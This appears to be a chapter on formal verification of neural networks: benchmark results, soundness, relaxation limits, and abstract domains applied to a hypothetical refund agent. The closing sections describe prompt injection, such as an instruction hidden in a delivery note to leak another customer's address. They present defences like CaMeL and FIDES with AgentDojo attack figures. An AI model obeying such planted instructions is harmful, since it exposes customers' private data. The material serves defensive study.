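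Researchers have studied *local robustness* more than any other property. A network is robust around an image it classifies correctly if changing any or all of its pixels by at most ε each never changes the label. A typical ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The output condition is that the correct label's score stays above every other score. Comparing separate bounds for each score works badly because the scores tend to rise and fall together. Verifiers therefore treat the difference between two scores as one more affine step and bound that difference, so whatever the scores have in common cancels out.

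Robustness suits verification because it assumes only that changed images should keep the label of the original, so the right answer for them doesn't have to be defined. This also limits what it can establish, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, as Singh and colleagues point out.

The best-known property that does not start from a sample input comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural version consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system picks the advice with the lowest score. One rule is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, "clear of conflict" must not have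 the lowest score. A verifier can check this rule because it consists of a condition on a box of inputs and a comparison of outputs. Engineers could write it down because distance, angle and speed already had agreed measures.

There are ten such rules. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 cases. In the original experiments, some cases took days and others never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per case, and three tools solved all 186. They proved that the rule held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

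Simpler tools show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a plain baseline, looks for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, which combines intervals with splitting of the five inputs, proved 85, even though intervals are the loosest domain and linear bounds are much tighter. Agate is an early version, so a mature tool of this type might do better.

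VNN-COMP also includes properties from other fields. Some require that a database network's prediction error stays below a limit, or that a drone returns to stable flight. Others require monotonicity, meaning that the output must not fall when a certain input rises. The shop might want its fraud score to be monotonic in the amount requested. Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's specification language could not express directly until the version released in 2026. Part of M2 needs this kind of comparison, but M2 concerns an agent built on a language model, and these tools handle far smaller networks.

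One chatbot benchmark, safeNLP, concerns medical questions and recognising when a user asks whether she is talking to a machine. Its creators produced variants of each sentence with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each variant into a point given by 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box around these points. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters (numbers set during training), and not the language model that produced the points. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, a problem called the embedding gap. The creators suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

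### How large a network can be

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. That figure flatters the field a little, because nearly a third of the cases came from safeNLP. Each tool ran on a single rented cloud machine, and the time limits for one benchmark were normally meant to add up to no more than six hours. Some of α,β-CROWN's results were:

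| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Time per case | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | collision-avoidance rules | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL, which predicts wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | robustness, monotonicity, if-then rules | about 6 min on average | 62 of 62 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | local robustness | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
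| cGAN image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | generated car is at the requested distance | about 17 min on average | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifying a huge network when only one pixel can change can be easier than verifying a small one when every pixel can change. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. The competition's largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

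The CIFAR-100 figure understates what the tools can do because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed images that plain linear bounds could already verify. However, the classifiers' developers had used linear bounds during training, and networks trained without verification in mind are usually much harder to verify.

In *certified training*, the training objective includes the verifier's bounds, so training adjusts the weights to improve both the bounds and the network's answers. Singh and colleagues write that a loose verifier restricts the network too much and reduces its accuracy, but a precise one makes the training problem too complicated to solve well.

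Training networks this way greatly reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way, which they describe as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
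| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255, a change that most people would still barely notice, roughly halves the certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent of images for the wide network in the second row, even with 1,000 seconds for each. If most of those images are robust, the wide network is more robust than the standard one above it, although this can't yet be proved and the table suggests the opposite.

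### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are especially hard to verify. A ReLU has one input, so two straight lines can enclose it, but a transformer's attention steps multiply pairs of values that both depend on the network's input. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated. If q can be anything from −1 to 1, for example, it returns [−1, 1] for q times q, even though that product is never negative. The attention products then pass through softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, so each share depends on all the scores. Methods for splitting such functions into cases exist, and α,β-CROWN uses one, but the cases are not as simple as ReLU's, which depend only on the sign of its input.

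VNN-COMP tests this with two vision transformers that classify images. They have two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team supplied them and kept them this small because transformers are so difficult to verify. The team also replaced the usual layer normalisation, which rescales values according to the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore affine. The two networks classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property is local robustness with ε = 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The 200 cases are all images for which simple linear bounds gave no proof and a thorough search found no counterexample. Based on the competition's totals, α,β-CROWN solved at least 82 of them.

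OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers, and the largest models have grown since. Better hardware will not close this gap soon, because the bounds also get looser with every layer. Newer abstract domains may help, and Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards one for large GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (2026). But none of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a model that generates text.

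Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because they run once for every token and take their own earlier output as input, whereas an image classifier runs once and returns a label. If the bounds at one step allow two different tokens, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and the number of continuations can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A robustness proof for a single step would show that the next token stays the same under small changes to the input numbers. The shop would need more than that to prove a statement about refunds.

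### When the verifier is wrong

A bug in a verifier, such as a wrong transfer function, can make its proofs about a network wrong. If the programmer forgets the constant in the upper bound on a ReLU and writes z/2 instead of z/2 + 1, the verifier in the fraud example computes y ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and returns "complies" for the property y ≤ 1.5. The property is false, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give a score of 2.

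A simple test can catch this by running the network on some ordinary inputs and checking that every value inside it lies within the verifier's bounds. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the first ReLU has the value 1, but the faulty bound allows at most 0.5. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes such a check. Checking each neuron is more sensitive than checking only the final verdict, which may happen to be right even though the rule is wrong. The test can still miss an error that appears only on inputs nobody tried.

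Another approach is to give verifiers problems with known answers. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from logical formulas, half of them satisfiable and half unsatisfiable. Another of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that every property in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench was false, so a tool that reported a proof probably had a bug. Most benchmarks can't reveal such bugs. The vision transformer benchmark is especially unlikely to reveal them because its creators removed the cases with known counterexamples.

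Rounding causes errors even when all the rules are right. If the exact upper bound is 2.5000001 and the computer rounds it to 2.5, the verifier returns "complies" without having proved it. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down keeps the result sound, but makes it slower to compute and slightly looser. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under rounding when their tool runs on an ordinary processor. Many of the fastest tools run on graphics processors, and their developers do not make that claim. The network also rounds when it runs, which is the weakness Szász and colleagues exploited.

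In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings, one accepting only exact counterexamples and the other allowing a tolerance of a millionth. Kaulen and colleagues report that under the tolerant rule, the number of wrong results rose from 5 to 17 for the tool NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV. The tools' answers were the same in both rankings, but the tolerant rule accepted more counterexamples, and each one counted against every tool that had reported a proof of the same property. Under the stricter rules of 2026, a counterexample whose input is exact but whose output misses the condition by up to 0.0001 cannot overturn a proof, but the tool that found it still gets full points.

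In 2026, five of the 13 tools had no wrong results, α,β-CROWN had one, and Agate had the most, with 955. These counts include cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. Such a bug causes false reports of violations but does not make the verifier unsound. A low count is also no evidence of soundness. SobolBox had only two wrong results, although it is unsound by design. It estimates the range of outputs from samples, so its "proofs" are well-informed guesses.

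The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no wrong results, although its authors had an AI system write it over two months (Claude Code, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8). However, the competition counts a false proof as wrong only if a tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points.

A verifier could instead produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. For the fraud scorer, the certificate would list the three cases from the branch-and-bound search and the inequality that settles each one. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that each inequality follows from the network's weights. It would not need the verifier's method for choosing the splits, so it could be short and simple enough for people to inspect or prove correct. Lean's small checker plays a similar role for proofs written by a language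 model. Researchers have built verifiers that produce such certificates, and the organisers of VNN-COMP would like to require them from every tool in the longer term, but so far a tool has to supply evidence only when it reports a violation.

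## What numerical domains cannot say about a qualitative mandate

A certificate can show that a bound on the fraud score is correct, but it can't help the shop with M3. A numerical proof can fall short of a mandate in three ways. The bounds may be too loose to prove a property that is true (precision), the regions of numbers may not match anything the mandate is about (meaning), or the verifier may bound a number that only stands in for what the mandate requires (substitution). Better algorithms and more computing time improve precision but do little about meaning or substitution.

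### Bounds that are too loose

Suppose the shop rates each request for two kinds of fraud, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and uses the larger rating. A ReLU network can compute this as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The result is obviously never above 1. To bound it, a verifier encloses the graph of the ReLU in a convex shape, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Since x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], the tightest such shape is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its upper edge is the same kind of linear bound as in the fraud example, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so

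max(x1, x2) ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This is the *convex barrier* described in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). A verifier that encloses each ReLU separately, using only that ReLU's input and output, cannot do better than the triangle. Rewriting the network doesn't help either. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle on every box. This is surprising because the exact answer is easy to find. The maximum never falls when an input rises, so its largest value is at the upper corner of the box.

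The verifier can do better if it also relates the ReLU to x2. Because x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, and adding x2 gives an upper bound of exactly 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this example to show what multi-neuron bounds, which consider several values in a layer together, can add. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation while still treating one ReLU at a time, by considering its separate inputs jointly.

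| Method | Upper bound on max(x1, x2) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 |
| Triangle around the ReLU | 1.5 |
| Bound that also uses x2 | 1 |
| Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 | 1 |

But multi-neuron bounds are limited too. In another example from Mao and colleagues, the first part of a network computes two values, u1 and u2, and the second part outputs |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pair (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), and the smallest output is 1. Any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A verifier that describes the first part by a convex shape therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0. Increasing the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Analysing several layers together removes the problem only if the verifier analyses all the layers at once. Mao and colleagues show that for any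 smaller share, even 99 per cent, there is a network on which the method fails.

Splitting also removes this barrier but, as usual, requires extra cases. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues compare, the strongest multi-neuron bounds that work layer by layer never need more cases than single-neuron bounds, and in one example they need exponentially fewer. Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that these bounds handle exactly. This result has limited use because the construction adds layers that clip the output to its exact range, which is what the bounds are supposed to find.

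Interval analysis also cannot prove some simple numerical requirements that a network can meet. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, the middle one with a different label from the other two. Each point should keep its label on every interval that stops short of the halfway mark to its neighbour. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but interval analysis cannot prove all of it for any ReLU network. The result is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart and each must keep its label within a distance α, interval analysis fails for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more. With α = 0.5 that is nine points, even though half of the line between them carries no requirement.

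The result for three points depends on regions that almost touch. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error ε above 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within ε of the exact ones. So if the shop leaves a gap between the requests that must pass and those it must block, a network that intervals can verify exists, though training may not find it. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies the corresponding question for networks that round. Intervals can also prove any property that holds with some margin, once the inputs are split into small enough pieces.

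In all of these examples, somebody had already stated the property in numbers, and it was true. The shop has no such statement for M3.

### Labels that look like numbers

Suppose the payment tool stores the outcome of a request as 0 for "denied", 1 for "escalated" (passed to a manager) or 2 for "approved". One branch of the code sets the outcome to 0 and the other sets it to 2. Where the branches meet, the analyser computes

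[0, 0] ⊔ [2, 2] = [0, 2],

which contains 1. If a rule requires a case number for every escalated request, the verifier now raises a false alarm about requests that the tool never escalates.

Changing the codes only changes which pair of labels cannot be joined exactly. With "approved" as 1 and "escalated" as 2, the join of "denied" and "approved" is exact, but the join of "denied" and "escalated" wrongly includes "approved". One of three labels on a line always lies between the other two. An interval relies on order and distance, which these labels lack. The analyser could follow each branch separately, but a domain that stores the set {denied, approved} itself is simpler. This is easy because there are only three labels and the tool records which one applies.

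### Where misleading sentences lie

Sentences have no short list of labels, so using a numerical domain on them requires first turning each sentence into a point, as the safeNLP benchmark does. A trained model called an *embedding function* does this, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. Proving M3 would then require a region of this space that contains every misleading reply and no others.

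No such region exists if replies are embedded on their own. The sentence "Our 14-day return window has closed" maps to the same point whoever receives it. It is a fair answer to a customer who has changed her mind about a kettle, but may well mislead one whose kettle has broken. Embedding the whole conversation and the order record would separate the two cases. Somebody would still have to find the region, which need not be a box or even a single piece. Readers would also disagree about replies near its edge.

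Joins are also a problem here, as they were with the status codes, because the smallest box around two misleading replies may also contain the points of honest ones. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) use the term *embedding gap* both for points that match no sentence and for cases where an embedding function puts sentences with different meanings close together.

Their study measures how much the gap matters for the same two tasks as in safeNLP. One is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because new laws forbid chatbots from misleading people about this. The other is recognising medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The verifier again had to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in a box, and the team tried several ways of drawing boxes around the sentences of the target class.

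They also counted how many new sentences fell inside the boxes. These were automatic variants of the original sentences, with typing errors, missing words or a different tense, for example. The preprint, *NLP Verification* (2024), reports these results:

| Boxes | Machine questions: boxes proved | Machine questions: new sentences inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: new sentences inside |
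|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with side 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes with side 0.1 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One box around the class, shrunk to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The share of boxes proved doesn't show how many new sentences those boxes contain. The smallest cubes had the highest share proved, but those around the medical questions contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Each point has 30 coordinates, so making the cubes ten times as wide increases their volume by a factor of 10³⁰, and almost none of the wider cubes are proved.

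Better-shaped boxes reduced this conflict. Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a sentence and several of its variants, and trained the classifier on the worst points they could find inside such boxes. With the best combination, the boxes that passed verification contained 70.6 per cent of the medical variants and 21.65 per cent of the variants of machine questions. This is a large improvement, but the percentages would probably be lower for real users' sentences, because the test variants were made with the same kinds of automatic changes as the variants used to draw the boxes.

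A proved box can also contain a sentence that doesn't belong there. "Are you a chump?" is not a question about being a machine, but its variant "You a chump" fell inside a box for such questions. The proof then guarantees that the classifier gives this sentence the wrong label. At most 0.09 per cent of the boxes contained a sentence of the wrong class, and none of those for medical questions did. These rates are low, but they come from testing known sentences, so they don't rule out other misplaced ones.

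Even the correct labels were partly in dispute. Two people compared 290 variants with their originals, and each judged that most (about 88 and 85 per cent) kept the same label. But they agreed poorly on which ones, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about which questions call for the chatbot to identify itself.

The approach can still help with a small part of M3. The shop could use such a classifier as a filter and send a fixed, honest answer whenever a customer asks whether she is talking to a machine. For questions inside the verified boxes, the language model then could not mislead her on this point.

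### A bound on a score

The shop could also avoid regions of meaning by training a network s, on replies its staff have marked, to score how misleading a reply is from 0 to 1. If a verifier then proves that s ≤ 0.2 for every reply in some set, it has proved a bound on the score, which may not match how misleading the replies are. Urban and Miné make a similar point about model checking, which explores every state of a simplified model of a system. Its guarantees hold for the model, and the user must make sure the model is faithful to the system.

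To reach a conclusion about the mandate, the shop needs another premise. If m is how misleading a reply really is, and s differs from m by at most δ for every reply in the set, then

m ≤ 0.2 + δ.

Testing s on marked replies gives its average error on a sample, which cannot establish δ because δ has to hold for every reply the proof covers. It is also doubtful that m exists for M3, because readers who disagree about the voucher reply would give it different values.

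If a toxicity-scoring network has learned to react mainly to swear words, it may give a low score to a reply that is polite but contemptuous. A proof that all replies score below 0.1 would then hold for the contemptuous reply too. Even a perfectly precise verifier would return the same verdict, because the bound is correct.

A fairness score also requires someone to decide which difference between groups counts as unfair. A verifier can bound either the difference in refund rates or the difference in how often valid claims are refused. Suppose the shop requires equal refund rates for two groups of 100 customers and pays 80 refunds in each. In the first group 90 claims were valid, so the shop refused at least 10 valid claims. In the second only 70 were valid, so it paid at least 10 invalid ones. The refund rates are equal, but customers in the first group have good reason to complain. If the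 shop had paid exactly the valid claims, the rates would have differed by 20 percentage points.

### Fairness as a comparison of two decisions

Some mandates that sound qualitative do have a usable numerical form. A good example is "a customer's sex must not affect the decision". If f is the decision, g the customer's sex and x everything else in the request, the specification is

f(x, g) = f(x, g′) for every x and every pair of values g and g′.

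As with local robustness, nobody has to define the right decision. Under the mandate's own wording, the only thing to measure is whether the decision changes.

Suppose the fraud score is x + 0.1·g, where x lies in [0, 1] and g is 0 or 1, and the shop blocks requests that score above 0.5. The verifier can analyse two copies of the network, one for each value of g. If it computes a separate interval for each copy's score, it gets [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1], so the difference could be anything from −0.9 to 1.1. A domain that also records that both copies receive the same x gives a difference of exactly 0.1. At x = 0.45 the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so of two otherwise identical requests, the shop would block only the one with g = 1. The verdict is "violates", and the shop gets this pair of requests to examine.

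The shop can satisfy the property by removing g from the network's inputs. The property still holds if the network then uses the customer's postcode or past purchases to much the same effect. Whether such use breaks the mandate depends on what the mandate's author meant by "affect". For a broader mandate such as "treat customers fairly", the property is at most a necessary condition, as N1 to N3 are for M3.

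A related mandate, "treat similar customers alike", can become a limit on how much the score changes for a given distance between two customers. This can also be checked, but someone has to choose how to measure the distance. If the shop decides that one more year as a customer counts as much as a 50-euro difference in the amount requested, the proof depends on that decision.

### Specifications that contain trained networks

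Many concepts can't be defined by a formula, but there are plenty of examples of them. A network trained on these examples can be used as part of the specification, so that more kinds of rules can be checked.

In a *neuro-symbolic specification*, a logical formula contains the answers of neural networks. Suppose customers upload photographs of faulty goods and a small network decides which claims to deny. The rule could be

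damaged(x) → ¬deny(x) for every photograph x in the region,

where "damaged" is a second network that recognises damage. A verifier can analyse the two networks as one larger network. The rule is now about damage, which no condition on individual pixels could express, but the reader has to trust the recogniser on every image in the region. If it overlooks hairline cracks, the rule does nothing for customers whose kettles have them. If it never answers "yes" in the region, the rule holds trivially. Reported violations also need checking, because the search for a counterexample may return an image that no camera would produce.

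A generative model can define the set of inputs instead. It turns a few numbers, which might control lighting and camera angle, into a picture, and the verifier checks the decision for every combination of these numbers within set ranges. This covers realistic changes that are hard to describe pixel by pixel, and having few inputs makes the proof easier, as with the image generators in VNN-COMP. The reader has to trust that the model can produce every picture that matters. If it can't generate scratches, for example, the proof doesn't cover photographs of scratched kettles.

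*Concept directions* are the simplest of these specifications to check. Researchers record a network's internal values for examples with and without some feature and find a direction v that separates the two groups. If h is the network's internal values on a new input, the specification might be v·h ≤ c for some limit c. This condition is linear, so checking it adds only one affine step to the analysis. However, it is hard to know what v measures. If most of the misleading examples mentioned vouchers, v may largely detect vouchers. For a large language model, the verifier would also have to bound h over a useful set of inputs, which is beyond current tools.

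The boxes in Casadio and colleagues' study are learned specifications too, since language models wrote some of the variants and an embedding model placed them. The team explicitly assumes that the variants keep the meaning of the original, and that the embedding model puts similar sentences close together and dissimilar ones far apart. As a partial check, they removed variants whose embeddings differed too much in direction from the original's. This slightly increased both the share of boxes proved and the share of new sentences inside them. But the filter relies on the embedding model whose reliability is in question, and the results of the similarity check varied by up to 15 per cent between embedding models.

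A learned specification is most useful when people can determine what the trained component should have answered. An inspector can examine a kettle and say whether it is damaged, so the shop can measure the recogniser's errors, correct them and repeat the proof. Staff who label replies as misleading or not will disagree about the voucher reply, but a network trained on their labels will still give it a score.

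## Abstract domains for labels, text, data flow and evidence

Regions of numbers suit the fraud score but are a poor fit for outcomes, messages and customer records. An analyser can describe these without numbers, as with the approvals under M1. The soundness of the result then depends largely on how the analysis treats a language model's output. If the analysis allows for every answer the model could give, a verdict of "complies" holds whatever the model does, but if it relies on the model's judgement, an error in that judgement can make the verdict wrong.

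### Sets of labels

The payment tool stores each outcome as "denied", "escalated" or "approved". At each point in the program, an analyser can describe the outcome by the set of labels it might have. There are eight sets, from the empty set, which means the program never reaches that point, to the set of all three, which excludes no label. A smaller set is more precise than a larger one that contains it, and the join of two sets is their union.

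If one branch of the code denies the request and the other approves it, the analyser computes

{denied} ∪ {approved} = {denied, approved}.

The interval version of this join added "escalated" and caused a false alarm about missing case numbers. Here the rule about escalated requests holds, because no request at this point can be escalated.

Transfer functions work label by label. If the next instruction may change "approved" to "escalated" for some customers, the set of possible labels grows from {denied, approved} to {denied, approved, escalated}. A test narrows it again, so a branch that runs only for denied requests starts with {denied}. In a loop the set can grow at most three times, so this domain needs no widening.

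Storing a separate set of possible labels for each variable loses relations between variables, as intervals do. Suppose the tool sends a rejection letter after each denial and a confirmation after each approval. If the analyser stores {denied, approved} for the outcome and {rejection, confirmation} for the letter, it cannot rule out a denied customer getting a confirmation. A set of pairs, {(denied, rejection), (approved, confirmation)}, is exact. But sets of combinations can become large, since ten variables with three labels each have 59,049 possible combinations.

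The analysis stays sound here even when a language model chooses the label. If the refund agent classifies each complaint as "faulty", "late" or "change of mind", the analyser can treat all three as possible. It might then prove that no classification leads to an unapproved payout above 200 euros. It can't prove the classification is right, so the agent could still file a broken kettle under "change of mind" and deny a valid claim.

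### Sets of strings

There are infinitely many possible messages, so an analyser can't list them all. It can describe a set of messages with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a message one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. Automaton A is at least as precise as automaton B if B accepts every message that A accepts. Their join accepts every message that either accepts.

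For example, one branch of the payment tool might write "Refund denied", while the other writes "Refund of ", an amount of one to three digits, and " euros". The transfer function for concatenation connects the automata for these three parts end to end. Where the branches meet, the analysis combines their automata into one that accepts exactly 1,111 messages: the denial and one for each possible string of digits. To prove that these messages never contain an email address, the verifier only has to check that none of the automaton's steps reads an "@".

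A domain that needs less computation stores only how a text begins. The join of "Refund denied" and "Refund of 40 euros" is then the set of all texts that begin with "Refund ". This set includes "Refund to anna@example.com", so the verifier would raise a false alarm.

Automata do need widening. If a loop adds one product name to a message on each pass, the automaton grows each time, so the analyser has to merge states until the automaton accepts a list of any length. Some sets also have no best automaton, such as the set of all texts whose brackets match at any depth of nesting. A *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for building texts that can refer to themselves, can describe this set exactly. However, no algorithm can always decide whether one grammar covers everything another can produce. An algorithm can decide whether an automaton covers everything a grammar produces, so a grammar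 is convenient for the program's output and an automaton for the specification.

A language model can write any text, so a sound description of its output is normally useless. Developers can change this with *constrained decoding*. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a text that the automaton or grammar accepts. It sets the probability of all other tokens to 0 and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.6, "denied" 0.3 and "escalated" 0.1. If the log contains no approval, the software rules out "approved", and the probabilities become 0.75 for "denied" and 0.25 for "escalated".

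Every finished answer then has the required form, although an answer cut off by a length limit may not. The automaton is a sound description of what the model can write, and building it requires no analysis of the model. The shop could build a new automaton for each conversation so that every order number in a reply belongs to the customer who is asking. This would enforce part of M2, but the agent could still refer to another customer's purchase without an order number, for example as "your neighbour's kettle".

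The guarantee covers only form. If a manager approved the refund but the log is incomplete, the restriction makes the agent tell the customer something false. The shop could also limit replies to the lawyer's 40 approved answers, but the model could then pick an answer meant for a different situation, which might well mislead the customer.

### Labels for who may read a value

Checking M2 means tracing values back to their sources. *Information-flow control* does this by attaching a label to each piece of data and updating the labels whenever a program combines data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of label that suits M2, the set of people who may read a value. When an agent combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result, so the join of two labels is their intersection. A label with fewer readers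 is higher in the order because it restricts more.

Suppose Anna's order record has the label {Anna, staff} and Ben's has {Ben, staff}. If the agent drafts a message from both, the label of the draft is

{Anna, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}.

Before the agent sends anything, a verifier checks that the label includes every recipient. It blocks this draft if the recipient is Anna. A message made only from her own record keeps the label {Anna, staff}, so she can receive it.

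These labels also help with scripts, whose internal steps don't appear in a trace. If the agent runs a script over Anna's and Ben's files, a label-tracking system gives the output the label {staff}, whatever the script did. This is sound, but causes a false alarm if the script copied only Anna's data.

A similar label can list everyone who may have written part of a value. Its join is the union, as with sets of outcomes, because anyone who influenced either part may have influenced the whole. Many systems use only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", and treat anything made with untrusted data as untrusted. This matters for M2 because Ben could attempt a prompt injection by hiding an instruction in a delivery note to send him Anna's address. To prevent this, a policy can forbid the agent to send messages on the basis of untrusted text.

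A language model's output is the hardest to label. In general, nobody can tell which part of a prompt influenced which part of the answer, so a sound transfer function has to give the answer the join of all labels in the prompt. Once the agent has read both Anna's and Ben's records, everything it writes has the label {staff}, and it can no longer reply to either of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem *label explosion*, in which every piece of data ends up labelled "everything" and the labels no longer serve their purpose.

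### CaMeL and FIDES

Two agent designs from 2025 limit label explosion by hiding data from the model that decides what to do.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts values from it, but it cannot call tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an interpreter then runs the plan and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never sees the email. It can still make the quarantined model extract the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

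FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. If a tool returns data whose label would restrict what the agent may do next, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the data. The planning model can also read the data itself, but its later actions then carry the data's label.

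Constrained decoding can limit the isolated model's answer to "yes" or "no". FIDES can include this limit in the label, using a small lattice that ranks yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy might then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email because it passes on at most one bit. The shop would be making a deliberate exception, though, since one bit can still trigger a wrong refund.

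Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted a few, which the team inspected and rejected.) The checks also stopped legitimate work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

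| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Switching on the checks lowers the average from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES raises it to 50. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Travel is an exception because the policies let many travel tools run on untrusted data, so the checks have little effect on the ordinary agent, and because GPT-4o often made mistakes with FIDES's variables.

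The perfect security result depends on the labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop has no such list of future attacks, so it could wrongly mark a field as trusted, and the checks could then miss an injection there.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. Of the other 48, 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and the policies blocked most of the rest.

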